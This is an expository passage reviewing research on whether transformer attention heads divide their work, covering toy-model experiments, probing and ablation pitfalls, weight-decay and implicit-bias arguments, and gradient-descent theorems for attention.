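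With the same architecture and training method, the outcome also depended on the training lists. In one series of experiments, the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list stayed close to 5 while the range of allowed gaps widened. With gaps from 2 to 11, one head did nearly all the sorting and the other had very small weights. When the largest allowed gap was between 12 and 19, the second head counteracted the first head's copying, which slightly improved the model's confidence. Once gaps could reach 21, the heads divided the numbers between them. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that on more uniform lists, a second head helps too little to stop weight decay from shrinking it.

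One comparison suggests that models can finish training on the same data with different arrangements of heads because of their training histories. A model whose heads had divided the numbers switched to the counteracting arrangement when training continued on lists with smaller gaps. A model that started with the counteracting arrangement kept it when training continued on the standard lists, although new models trained on those lists learn to divide the numbers. It is unclear whether the models that finished on the standard lists reached the same loss, and all these models used Adam rather than plain SGD.

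The heads divided the labour much less in the second task. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers to determine whether a string of 0s, 1s and irrelevant 2s contains more 1s than 0s, and then output an end marker. Most of their experiments used 16 heads, although they showed by construction that one very small head could solve the whole task.

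About half the heads each learned to solve the whole counting problem, though they could have divided it, with one tracking the 0s and another the 1s. These heads gave roughly equal attention to 0s and 1s and ignored the 2s. About 40% of the heads failed because they attended to the 2s or strongly favoured either 0s or 1s. Zsámboki and colleagues conclude that the heads act much like an ensemble, a group of models that attempt the same problem and pool their answers.

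Training the heads together did not help either. In experiments with the smallest possible heads and two-dimensional token vectors, 1.7% of heads trained alone separated the two cases perfectly, compared with 0.2% of heads trained in groups of 64.

I think the counting result is a real problem for any claim that training generally pushes heads toward separate jobs. A modular solution existed, and the training objective had no term that rewarded or penalised differences between heads, yet the heads mostly duplicated each other. The result does not rule out a weaker bias toward specialisation, because Zsámboki and colleagues did not compare the ensemble's loss with that of a modular solution. Improving many complete counters may also be easier during training than coordinating two partial ones.

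### Why the measurements disagree

The claim that half of the counting heads solved the task is based on a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the output of each head, and about half of the heads gave accuracies above 98%. They then tried ablation, which means disabling components. They tested each head with the other 15 set to zero and the model's own output layer in place, and all but one scored 50%, no better than guessing.

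Both results are correct. Three or four heads were typically enough for a nearly perfect probe, while perfect accuracy under ablation took all 16, so the heads are highly redundant by the first measure but not by the second. Each head's output contains the answer, but most heads also add a constant offset toward one of the two possible answers. These offsets balance only when the model adds up all the heads, and the model uses them to produce the end marker at the right time.

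The results also depend on the type of ablation. Setting a head's output to zero removes its constant offset along with its information. Replacing the output with an average, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps the offset and removes only what varies with the input. In the counting model, replacing the other heads' outputs with averages instead of zeroing them would probably have made single heads look far more capable.

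Attention patterns can also mislead about whether a head still contributes to induction. Some of Xu's early induction heads later became duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. They no longer passed the attention test for induction, but disabling them still harmed induction, because finding the earlier copy is one step of the process. Other early induction heads came to attend mainly to the first token and did stop contributing, but the attention test alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

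An attention pattern can also look meaningless when it is not. Luger and colleagues saw their country-and-city head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, where an earlier head had stored information about Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An attention map shows which position a head reads from, but not what information earlier layers may have stored there.

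Finally, other components can compensate for a missing head. Urdshals and Urdshals cite evidence of such self-repair in the language model GPT-2. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will call both unimportant, even though removing both would ruin performance on the task. A specialised head can also seem unimportant if a later layer takes over its job only after the head is deleted. The early pruning results may therefore understate how many heads have a role in normal operation.

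A comparison of two optimisers could still be valid despite these errors if they affected both sets of models equally, but with ablation they might not. If one optimiser produces more overlapping heads, its models also have more spare capacity to compensate for a deleted head, so ablation could be more misleading for them than for the other optimiser's models.

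## When does the loss reward separate heads, and when is it indifferent?

The loss depends on a layer's heads only through the sum of their outputs, so it rewards separate heads only when shared heads cannot produce the same sum. When both arrangements give identical predictions, a penalty on the weights may still favour one of them.

### Two specialised heads and two blended heads

Suppose a task requires a layer to compute

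$$A_1XM_1+A_2XM_2,$$

where *X* is the layer's input, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are attention patterns, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are output-value parts, or maps for short. Two specialised heads can compute one term each. Two blended heads can compute the same sum, much as in the earlier two-token example from Yüksel and colleagues:

| | Attention pattern | Map |
|---|---|---|
| First head | $0.75A_1+0.25A_2$ | $1.5M_1-0.5M_2$ |
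| Second head | $0.25A_1+0.75A_2$ | $-0.5M_1+1.5M_2$ |

Both patterns are valid, since a weighted average of two sets of non-negative weights that sum to one is another such set. Multiplying out gives four products:

| Product | From the first head | From the second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1XM_1$ | 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 | 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125 | 1 |
| $A_1XM_2$ | 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.375 | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 0 |
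| $A_2XM_1$ | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.375 | 0 |
| $A_2XM_2$ | 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125 | 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 | 1 |

The two unwanted products cancel, and the layer's output is unchanged.

There is nothing special about these proportions. Let the first head's pattern be $pA_1+(1-p)A_2$ and the second's $qA_1+(1-q)A_2$. As long as *p* and *q* differ, the following maps give the required sum:

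$$N_1=\frac{(1-q)M_1-qM_2}{p-q},\qquad N_2=\frac{pM_2-(1-p)M_1}{p-q}.$$

The possible values of $p$ and $q$ form a square, and every point off the diagonal $p=q$ is a solution. The heads are specialised only at two corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is the same at every solution, so if training reliably ends at those corners, something other than the loss must be responsible.

### What breaks the tie

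The example assumes that one head can produce the blended pattern. That is easy if each pattern depends only on position, but often impossible if it depends on the content of the text. Suppose $A_1$ attends to the previous token and $A_2$ spreads its attention evenly over earlier copies of the current token. With one earlier copy, a head can mix them 0.75 to 0.25 by giving the previous token an exponentiated score of 3 and the copy an exponentiated score of 1. With three copies, the same head splits its attention equally between the previous token and the copies. Because the maps are fixed, the unwanted products cannot cancel for every number of copies, so the loss itself rewards separate heads.

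The size of a head can also break the tie. The rank of a head's map, which is the number of independent directions it can carry, cannot exceed the length of the head's internal vectors. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ each have rank 40 and use different directions, each blended map has rank 80. Heads with internal vectors of length 64 could then implement the specialised solution but not the blended one. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ each had rank 20, both solutions would fit and the tie would remain.

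When both fit, weight decay can favour one over the other. In the simplest case, $M_1$ and $M_2$ have rank one and unit size, and their row spaces are orthogonal, as are their column spaces. A head stores its map as a product $W_VW_O$. For a rank-one map of size σ, the two factors can have sizes *a* and *b* with $ab=\sigma$, and the penalty $a^2+b^2$ reaches its minimum of 2σ when *a* and *b* are equal. For maps of higher rank, the smallest penalty is twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values (the sizes of the map along its independent directions).

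The blended map $1.5M_1-0.5M_2$ has singular values 1.5 and 0.5, so its nuclear norm is 2. The other blended map has the same norm, so the total is 4, compared with 2 for the specialised maps. For general proportions the total is $2/|p-q|$, which is smallest in the two fully specialised cases. Weight decay on these matrices therefore favours specialised heads even though the predictions are identical.

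This example is an illustration, not a measurement of trained models, and it depends on the two maps having nothing in common. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ were the same map *M*, both blended maps would also equal *M*, and blending would carry no extra penalty. A single head with the pattern $\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)$ and the map $2M$ could then produce the same output as the two heads together.

The illustration also leaves out the query-key weights, where the penalty tends to favour blending, as in the two-token example. Putting 99% of the attention on one of two positions requires a score difference of ln 99, or about 4.6, compared with about 1.1 for the blended patterns. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the inputs and maps. The noise in SGD might also favour either separate or blended heads when both have the same loss.

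A note in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, describes a penalty meant to favour separate heads more directly. For each head, it multiplies the nuclear norms of the query-key and output-value parts and raises the product to a power β between 1/2 and 1. For independent skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if the current token is B and A occurred earlier, predict C", the penalty favours giving each rule its own head.

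Two comparisons show why β has to lie in that range. Suppose one rule needs a norm of 1 in each part of a head. A head that implements two unrelated rules has norms of 2 and 2, so its penalty is $4^\beta$, while two separate heads have a total penalty of 2. The separate heads have the lower penalty if β is above 1/2. If two heads with the same attention pattern instead each produce half the output of a single rule, their total penalty is $2\times(1/2)^\beta$, which is more than the penalty of 1 for a single head if β is below 1.

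Ordinary weight decay in effect adds the two norms instead of multiplying them. The penalty is then 2 + 2 for one head with both rules and (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) for two heads with one rule each, which is the same. So weight decay can discourage heads from blending two overlapping computations, but it may neither favour nor discourage combining several unrelated ones in one head. This is one possible reason language models contain heads like the one Luger and colleagues found, which handles line breaks, years and long words.

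### When one head is not enough

Some tasks require a second head for good predictions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3, an artificial process with three hidden states and three possible tokens. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and otherwise stays where it is. Each token gives noisy evidence about the state, so the model has to combine evidence from the tokens it has seen so far to predict the next one well.

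Older hints are worth less because the state may have changed since. If the process is in a given state now, the probability that it is in the same state *n* steps later is

$$\frac13+\frac23\lambda^n,\qquad \lambda=1-3x.$$

The number λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and it sets how fast the hints lose their value. With *x* = 0.15, λ is 0.55, so a hint keeps 0.55 of its original value after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the head's attention decayed with distance at about this rate, almost regardless of which tokens were in the sequence.

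If *x* is above 1/3, λ is negative. At *x* = 1/2, for example, the process is never in the same state twice in a row. A hint of state 1 from one step ago is evidence against state 1 now, while the same hint from two steps ago is evidence for it. The required weights therefore alternate in sign (−0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on). A single head cannot produce this alternation, because attention weights cannot be negative and a head applies the same map at every distance.

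Models with one head made worse predictions in these cases, and adding a second head fixed the problem. The two heads applied maps pointing in opposite directions, and the difference between their contributions gave the alternating weights. In the theoretical solution, one head covers even distances and the other odd distances. Piotrowski and colleagues used the Adam optimiser without weight decay, so a penalty on the weights cannot explain the result.

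Even here, the loss requires the two heads to differ, but not to split exactly into even and odd distances. Only the difference between their attention patterns matters, so adding the same extra attention to both leaves the loss unchanged, as long as each pattern still sums to one. Piotrowski and colleagues also note that the details of their theory no longer hold when the first layer has many heads, and they leave open why gradient descent finds these solutions.

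*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026) gives another example. In the usual version of the task, a model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. On a symbolic version, a one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy. A single head attends about equally to both names and cannot identify the correct one.

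The number of heads a task needs also depends on what the network does with their output. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) examines tasks that are easy for a single head followed by a linear classifier, and gives a lower bound on the number of heads needed to support the tasks together. But one head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function, given long enough vectors or precise enough numbers. This may not help much in practice. Piotrowski and colleagues' models had a 256-unit network after the attention layer, and one head still fell short when λ was negative.

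### Shai's predictions for two processes

Adam Shai, a co-author of the Mess3 study, publicly predicted how many heads a transformer would need for two independent Mess3 processes running in parallel, depending on their decay rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. He made the prediction before running the experiment, in which each token the model sees encodes one token from each process.

The predictions follow from the same reasoning as before. Let $A_h(n)\ge 0$ be the attention that head *h* puts on the token *n* steps back, and let $c_{hf}$ be the strength, positive or negative, with which its map passes on the hint about process *f*. The layer needs to achieve

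$$\sum_h c_{hf}A_h(n)=\lambda_f^{\,n}$$

for both processes and every distance *n*.

| Decay rates | Predicted heads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | Both processes need the same attention pattern |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | Each process needs its own pattern |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | One head for the first process; the second needs one for even distances and one for odd |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | One head for even distances and one for odd, both serving both processes |

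In the last case, the rates are 0.7 and −0.7, so the required weights have the same size at every distance and differ only in sign. The first process needs the sum of the even and odd patterns, and the second needs their difference, so both heads contribute to both processes even though the processes are independent. This case looks odd at first because a faster-decaying second process supposedly needs more heads.

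The third prediction seems too high, at least if non-negativity is the only constraint. Consider two heads with attention proportional to

$$0.7^n+(-0.3)^n\quad\text{and}\quad 0.7^n-(-0.3)^n.$$

Neither expression is ever negative, because $0.7^n$ is at least as large as $0.3^n$. Half the sum of the two patterns is $0.7^n$, which is what the first process needs, and half the difference is $(-0.3)^n$, which is what the second needs. At a distance of one step, for example, the patterns are 0.4 and 1.0, giving 0.7 and −0.3. (Attention weights also have to sum to one. A head can put its leftover attention on the current token, which complicates the predicted solutions in the same way.)

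So the third head is necessary only if each head must serve a single process, because two blended heads can produce the same weights. The second prediction needs a similar qualification, because the heads can blend the two attention patterns that decay rates of 0.7 and 0.3 require, as in the example with $A_1$ and $A_2$. We can't tell whether heads will specialise by counting how many a task needs.

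The fourth case also can't occur in the standard Mess3 process. A decay rate of −0.7 would require *x* to be about 0.57, which would make the probability of staying in the same state negative. The lowest possible rate is −0.5, so a test would have to use rates such as 0.5 and −0.5, or a different process.

### Separate factors, shared heads

Later experiments with independent processes found a clear separation inside the network, but not between the heads. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes at once, three of them Mess3 and two of another type. They combined the five outputs into a single token, one of 432 possible, and nothing in the training data indicated that the tokens had parts.

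A model can track every combination of hidden states across the five three-state processes, which takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, or it can track each process separately, which takes two dimensions per process and 10 in total. When the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses no information, so both representations can achieve the same loss.

The trained models used the separate records. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in their internal activity fell to about 10 during training, compared with 135 for the full set of combinations. The records were in orthogonal subspaces, so changing one left the others unaffected. The main models had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold all the combinations, but Shai and colleagues found similar results in models with 480.

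Shai and colleagues also tested data in which the processes were not quite independent, so that separate records lost some information. The models still learned separate records first, then gradually used more dimensions to improve their predictions. They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, a built-in tendency to represent the parts separately. They used Adam without weight decay, so the preference did not come from an explicit penalty.

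This is good evidence for a modular tendency when the loss is indifferent, but it concerns the directions in which the model stores information, not the heads that write it. Heads add their outputs into a shared set of vectors, and any head can write to several subspaces at once. A model could therefore keep five records in separate subspaces while every head contributed to all five.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tested whether models that store independent factors separately also use separate heads to update them. The models stored the factors in orthogonal subspaces, but the same attention circuits could update more than one factor, because the task determines only the heads' total contribution.

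The study describes heads that each handle one factor, heads that each handle several, and heads that combine to handle a single factor. The arrangement that emerges depends on the factors' decay rates, the number of heads and the training dynamics. Sharing makes individual attention patterns hard to interpret, even if the layer as a whole computes something precise and predictable.

To recover that computation, the study introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with what each head's map writes into a given subspace. The blended heads show why such a measure works. If we weight each head's pattern by how much of $M_1$ its map contains, we get

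$$1.5(0.75A_1+0.25A_2)-0.5(0.25A_1+0.75A_2)=A_1.$$

The two heads together attend according to $A_1$, although neither does so alone. The same calculation for $M_2$ gives $A_2$. Every blend gives the same result, so we can tell from it what the layer computes but not how specialised its heads are.

These findings support the general idea behind Shai's predictions, that decay rates affect how heads divide the work. But the division also depends on the number of available heads and the dynamics of training. The study's abstract does not give separate results for the four predictions. The best direct support is for their main premise, that a negative decay rate requires a second head, which Piotrowski and colleagues had already shown for a single process.

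Language models show signs of similar freedom. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models trained from different random starting weights. Attention heads varied considerably between runs, especially in the middle layers, while the shared vectors to which the heads add their outputs were comparatively stable. We would expect this if the loss constrained the sum more tightly than the individual heads. The heads were also more stable with weight decay, which fits the idea that a penalty narrows the choice among solutions with equal loss. However, neither result shows that the stable heads were more specialised, since training could settle every time on the same arrangement in which heads share the work.

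In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, many of the learned attention components seemed to have specific semantic roles even though they were spread across heads. This also suggests that a language model's computation may have recognisable parts that do not correspond to its heads.

### When the loss rewards spreading a function over several heads

In some tasks, a model has more functions to perform than heads, and the loss can then reward having several heads carry out each function jointly. Researchers call this attention head superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more features than they have neurons.

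Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced an early toy model of the idea, using skip-trigrams that share an earlier token. For example, if 0 occurred earlier, the model should predict C₁ after B₁, C₂ after B₂, and so on. A head that attends to 0 reads the same information from it whatever the current token is, so its output can't determine whether C₁ or C₂ should follow. One solution is to give each rule its own head, which attends to 0 only when the current token is that rule's B token. This is impossible when there are more rules than heads, and the trained model's solution in that case looked like superposition.

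The task turned out to be easier than that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected the earlier interpretation by showing that two heads are enough, however many rules there are. The first head reads the current token and promotes the matching answer, as if 0 had occurred earlier. The second head attends to 0 if it is present and then contributes nothing. If 0 is absent, the second head reads the current token instead and cancels the first head's contribution:

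| Sequence | First head | Second head | Total for C₁ after B₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not contain 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Neither head can implement one of the rules alone. The first would predict C₁ after every B₁, and the second never promotes an answer. But each has a clear role, promoting answers or cancelling them, so the heads count as specialised if we divide the task into steps but not if we divide it into rules. If there are enough heads, one head per rule also works, so low loss requires the shared arrangement only when there are too few. Anthropic presented both notes as preliminary results.

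A later toy model gave a better example of heads sharing a function without needing to. Each sequence contained two signal tokens, chosen from 1, 2, 3 and 4 with repeats allowed, among irrelevant tokens. The model had to output a label for the pair, regardless of order. Its two heads usually learned opposite priorities. One attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order, so together they always covered both signal tokens. For the pair 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3 and the second to 4. Each head promoted several labels, but only the correct one received strong support from both.

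But one head can solve this task if its internal vectors have at least four dimensions. It attends equally to the two signal tokens. Each token adds 2 points to every pair that contains it, except the pair in which it occurs twice, which gets 3. The correct pair always gets the most points. For the tokens 3 and 4, the pair (3, 4) gets 4 points, while (3, 3) and (4, 4) get 3 each. For two 4s, the pair (4, 4) gets 6 points and every other pair gets at most 4.

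Models with two heads of sufficient size still tended to learn the opposite priorities. Training seemed to favour sharing over a simpler solution, which is a counterexample to the idea that it always leads to one function per head. The two solutions may still have had different losses. Both classify every pair correctly, but the loss also depends on how confident the model is, and two heads may reach high confidence with smaller weights or in fewer training steps.

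Another toy model described in Transformer Circuits Thread had five "true attentional features", each a separate attention function, but only two heads. A learned matrix mixed the features into the heads, and the model was trained to reproduce the output of all five. The features formed a regular geometric pattern across the two heads, but mainly when their output-value parts were sparse, with most entries equal to zero. When these parts were dense, there was usually little sign of superposition. This is plausibly because sparse outputs seldom interfere with each other, so sharing a head reduces accuracy less.

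A different architecture and objective can undo these arrangements. *Gated Attention Blocks* trained a modified attention layer to imitate the original one on a version of the first skip-trigram task. The new layer had gates on its query-key parts and a penalty that encouraged sparsity. It reproduced the original behaviour while confining each previously shared representation to a single modified head. The gates gave these heads abilities that ordinary heads lack, so the result does not show that the original model could have separated its heads without performing worse.

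## Which solutions does gradient descent prefer when many fit equally well?

Researchers have proved, for some simple models, which solution noise-free gradient descent reaches when many fit the data equally well. Depending on the model, it is the smallest, the sparsest or roughly the lowest-rank one. None of these properties amounts to a division of labour between heads, and nearly all such proofs for attention cover a single head.

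### Theorems about models without attention

A linear regression model predicts with a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of its inputs. If it has more weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of $w$ usually fit the data exactly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that gradient flow on the squared error converges to the one closest to the starting point. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, a result that *From Approximation to Emergence* also proves. This happens because every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights only move within the span of those inputs. In the earlier toy example with $v_1+v_2=2$, the theorem implies that two heads starting at zero end at (1, 1).

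In classification, by contrast, if a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow but never reaches zero. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The nearest examples determine this direction because the loss on an example falls exponentially with its margin. Once two examples have margins of 10 and 20, the first has about 22,000 times the loss of the second and contributes nearly all of their combined gradient. The distance to the final direction shrinks very slowly, like 1/log *T* after *T* steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

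In matrix factorisation, the model is a product $W=W_2W_1$ and the data determine only some entries of $W$. Suppose three entries of a two-by-two matrix must equal 1. The fourth could be anything, but only the value 1 gives a matrix of rank one. From very small starting weights, gradient flow tends toward such low-rank solutions. Each component of the product grows in proportion to its current size, so the component with the most support in the data becomes large while the others are still negligible, and it may fit the data on its own. Later work refuted an early conjecture that gradient flow minimises the nuclear norm here. According to Vardi, gradient flow behaves more like a greedy search that raises the rank step by step, and nobody has found an exact formula for what it minimises.

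Diagonal linear networks are linear models with each weight written as a difference of squares, $w_i=a_i^2-b_i^2$. If all the $a_i$ and $b_i$ start at the same tiny value α, gradient flow finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is usually sparse. This happens because the squares make each weight grow in proportion to its size, so a small advantage compounds.

### Small and large starting weights

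With a large α, the same network prefers the smallest Euclidean norm instead. Take a single training example that requires $w_1+2w_2=2$. The sparse solution is (0, 1), and the one with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.8). Solving the gradient flow equations for four starting values gives:

| Starting value α | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ | Growth of $a_2$ during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 100-fold |
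| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.2% |

The second weight has twice the effect on the prediction, so it grows exponentially at twice the rate. Starting from α = 0.01, $a_1^2$ grows 100-fold while $a_2^2$ grows 10,000-fold, which leaves the first weight close to zero. Starting from α = 10, a tiny relative change is enough to fit the data, so the second weight's faster growth has no time to compound.

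The last row is an example of the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime. A larger network in this regime barely changes its features (what its internal units respond to) and fits the data by adjusting how it combines them. Small starting weights produce the feature-learning regime, in which the features do change. An attention head in the lazy regime would roughly keep its random initial attention pattern, so it could not learn to find the previous token, for example. The boundary between the regimes also depends on when training stops. Vardi describes diagonal classifiers where training favours sparse solutions if it continues indefinitely, but favours solutions with small Euclidean norms if it stops at a fixed loss and the starting weights were large for that loss. Random label noise can also restore the preference for sparse solutions.

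These preferences do not always carry over to nonlinear networks. For a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, no useful function of the weights describes exactly which solution gradient flow reaches on the squared error. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on the same loss need not approach low rank. A broader theorem for classification covers homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. If the loss becomes small enough, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a maximum margin. A transformer is not homogeneous, because of its softmax and the connections that carry each layer's input past the layer.

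### A maximum-margin choice of tokens

The same idea reappears in attention, with tokens in place of training examples. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, analysed one head with a fixed output vector *v* and a trainable query *p*. If the correct label *Y* is +1 or −1, the score of token $x_t$ is $Y\,v\cdot x_t$, so a token with a high score pushes the prediction the right way. The loss is lowest with all the attention on the highest-scoring token. Softmax gets there only as *p* becomes infinitely long. The direction that *p* can approach is the solution of

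$$\min_p\|p\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot(k_{\text{best}}-k_t)\ge 1$$

for every other token *t* in every training sequence, where $k_t$ is the key of token *t*. This direction separates the best token's key from the others by the largest margin.

Gradient descent is guaranteed to find this direction from any starting point only when there is one training sequence and its other tokens all have equal scores. More generally, it can select a token that outscores only its closest competitors. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, proved convergence from any initial direction for many sequences, if the tokens are nearly orthogonal and the non-optimal tokens within each sequence still have equal scores. They normalised the length of each gradient step, and the distance to the final direction then shrinks at least as fast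 as $t^{-3/4}$. Their theorem is also limited to one head.

The implicit bias in these models is gradient descent's choice among query-key weights that select the same tokens. The sharpness of the attention is not an implicit bias, because the loss rewards it. Attention also does not always end up on one token. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* proves that a single self-attention layer trained on next-token prediction picks out a set of high-priority tokens and then outputs a mixture of them.

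The preferred direction also depends on whether the head trains its query-key weights as one matrix or two. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares these options for a single head. Training the product $W=KQ^\top$ directly favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), while training *K* and *Q* separately favours a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values 1.41 and 0, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 1.41. Training separate matrices therefore favours low rank more strongly.

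For separate matrices, Tarzanagh and colleagues studied the best solution under a limit on the size of the weights as that limit was raised, rather than gradient descent itself. Their experiments suggested that gradient descent reaches the same solution. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later proved the nuclear-norm result for gradient flow, again with one head and a fixed output vector. The proof requires *K* and *Q* to be diagonal, or suitably aligned with the data at the start, and assumes that the weights settle into a direction. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), the heads of a small trained model were only roughly low-rank. The largest singular value accounted for 39% to 57% of the sum of squared singular values of each head's query-key matrix.

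### Sharp attention without a reward for it

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies a model in which the loss does not reward sharp attention. The model has one attention pattern and a separate trainable value vector for each position, so any pattern can produce any output, given suitable values. Under the logistic loss, gradient flow still ends with all the attention on one position.

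Let $s_i$ be the attention on position *i*, $a_i$ its score before the softmax, and $u_i$ how far its value vector points in the desired direction. If the desired direction has length one, training follows

$$\dot u_i=\gamma s_i,\qquad \dot a_i=\gamma s_i\Big(u_i-\sum_j s_ju_j\Big),$$

where γ is a positive error signal that shrinks as the loss falls. Suppose two positions start with half the attention each and have $u_1=0.2$ and $u_2=0.1$. The average is 0.15, so the score of the first position rises and that of the second falls. The first position then gets more attention, which makes its value grow faster, which attracts still more attention.

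This is an implicit bias in the strict sense, but its strength depends on the loss. With squared error, γ usually vanishes before attention has moved entirely to one position. The effect did not appear when Varre and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid for each position, which removes the comparison with the average. In two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, attention was much sharper with softmax than with sigmoid, as the theory predicts.

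*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a related effect in a minimal model of an induction circuit. Even with squared error, the model's query-key weights can keep growing in the maximum-margin direction, although finite weights may fit the data. The proof covers one trainable query-key matrix and assumes certain behaviour during training.

### Ranks that grow one at a time

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues) states a theorem for transformers with many heads and layers. The theorem assumes that every attention matrix is diagonal and that only the attention weights are trained, starting from a very small size α. Training then goes through stages. In each stage, the loss plateaus for a time proportional to log(1/α), then drops rapidly, and at most one head gains rank, by at most one, in either its query-key or its output-value part.

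The mechanism resembles that of diagonal linear networks. If *u* and *v* are matching diagonal entries of two matrices that the head multiplies together, their sum obeys

$$\frac{d(u+v)}{dt}=g\,(u+v),$$

where *g* measures how much a larger product *uv* would reduce the loss. Near zero, *g* is almost constant and growth is exponential. The first entries to reach ordinary size end the plateau. In vision and language transformers without the theorem's restrictions, Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found that the difference between the trained and initial weights had low rank, which rose gradually. The trained weights themselves need not have low rank, because the random initial weights usually don't.

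The theorem covers many heads but does not show that they divide the labour, since one head could gain every new component. The proof also assumes that a single pair of entries grows fastest in the first stage. Head-permutation symmetry rules this out for a layer with several heads, because near zero all its heads are nearly identical and matching entries have the same *g*.

Suppose the winning pair of entries occurs in two heads and starts twice as large in the first. Both pairs grow by the same factor, so the first head's entries are still twice as large at the end of the stage. Each head contributes the product *uv*, which is therefore four times as large in the first head. The first head supplies 80% of the new component and the second supplies 20%. Later stages could widen the gap, but the theorem does not show that they do.

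### The EM-like account of specialisation

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra make a more direct claim about specialisation in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (December 2025). They argue that training on cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction, makes attention specialise in a way that resembles expectation-maximisation (EM), a method for tasks such as clustering. EM gives each data point a partial share in every cluster, moves each cluster's centre to the weighted average of its points, and repeats the two steps. In the analogy, attention weights are the shares and value vectors are the centres.

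Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and $r_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at *i*. The number $b_{ij}=r_i\cdot v_j$ is then the rate at which the loss rises as more of value $v_j$ enters that output. A gradient step of size η changes the attention score $s_{ij}$ and the value by

$$\Delta s_{ij}=-\eta\,\alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij}-\sum_k\alpha_{ik}b_{ik}\Big),\qquad \Delta v_j=-\eta\sum_i\alpha_{ij}r_i.$$

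Attention shifts toward values that reduce the loss more than average, and each value changes mainly to reduce the loss at the positions that attend to it most. Both effects follow exactly from the chain rule. Together they form the same feedback loop that Varre and colleagues traced to its final state in a simpler model.

The comparison with EM is much looser. EM alternates between its two steps, while gradient descent changes scores and values at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues present EM as an interpretation and do not derive an objective that the updates are guaranteed to improve. Their experiments do not test for alternation. In the main experiment, a single head predicts the next of eight symbols in a random sequence, and the "EM-like" version differs from ordinary training only in using a learning rate ten times higher for the values. After 1,000 steps, the average loss over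 five runs was 1.970 with the higher rate and 2.058 without it. Assigning equal probability to all eight symbols gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.079, so ordinary training had barely improved on that baseline. Raising the rate tenfold for all the weights might have helped just as much, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

The evidence is firmer that attention can settle before the rest of a model. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) analysed a one-head model that determines whether the first and last symbols of a sequence match. They proved that the attention weights first grow quickly and then stay almost fixed while the output weights approach a maximum-margin classifier. They used a different step size for attention in the first phase, which may partly explain why attention settles first.

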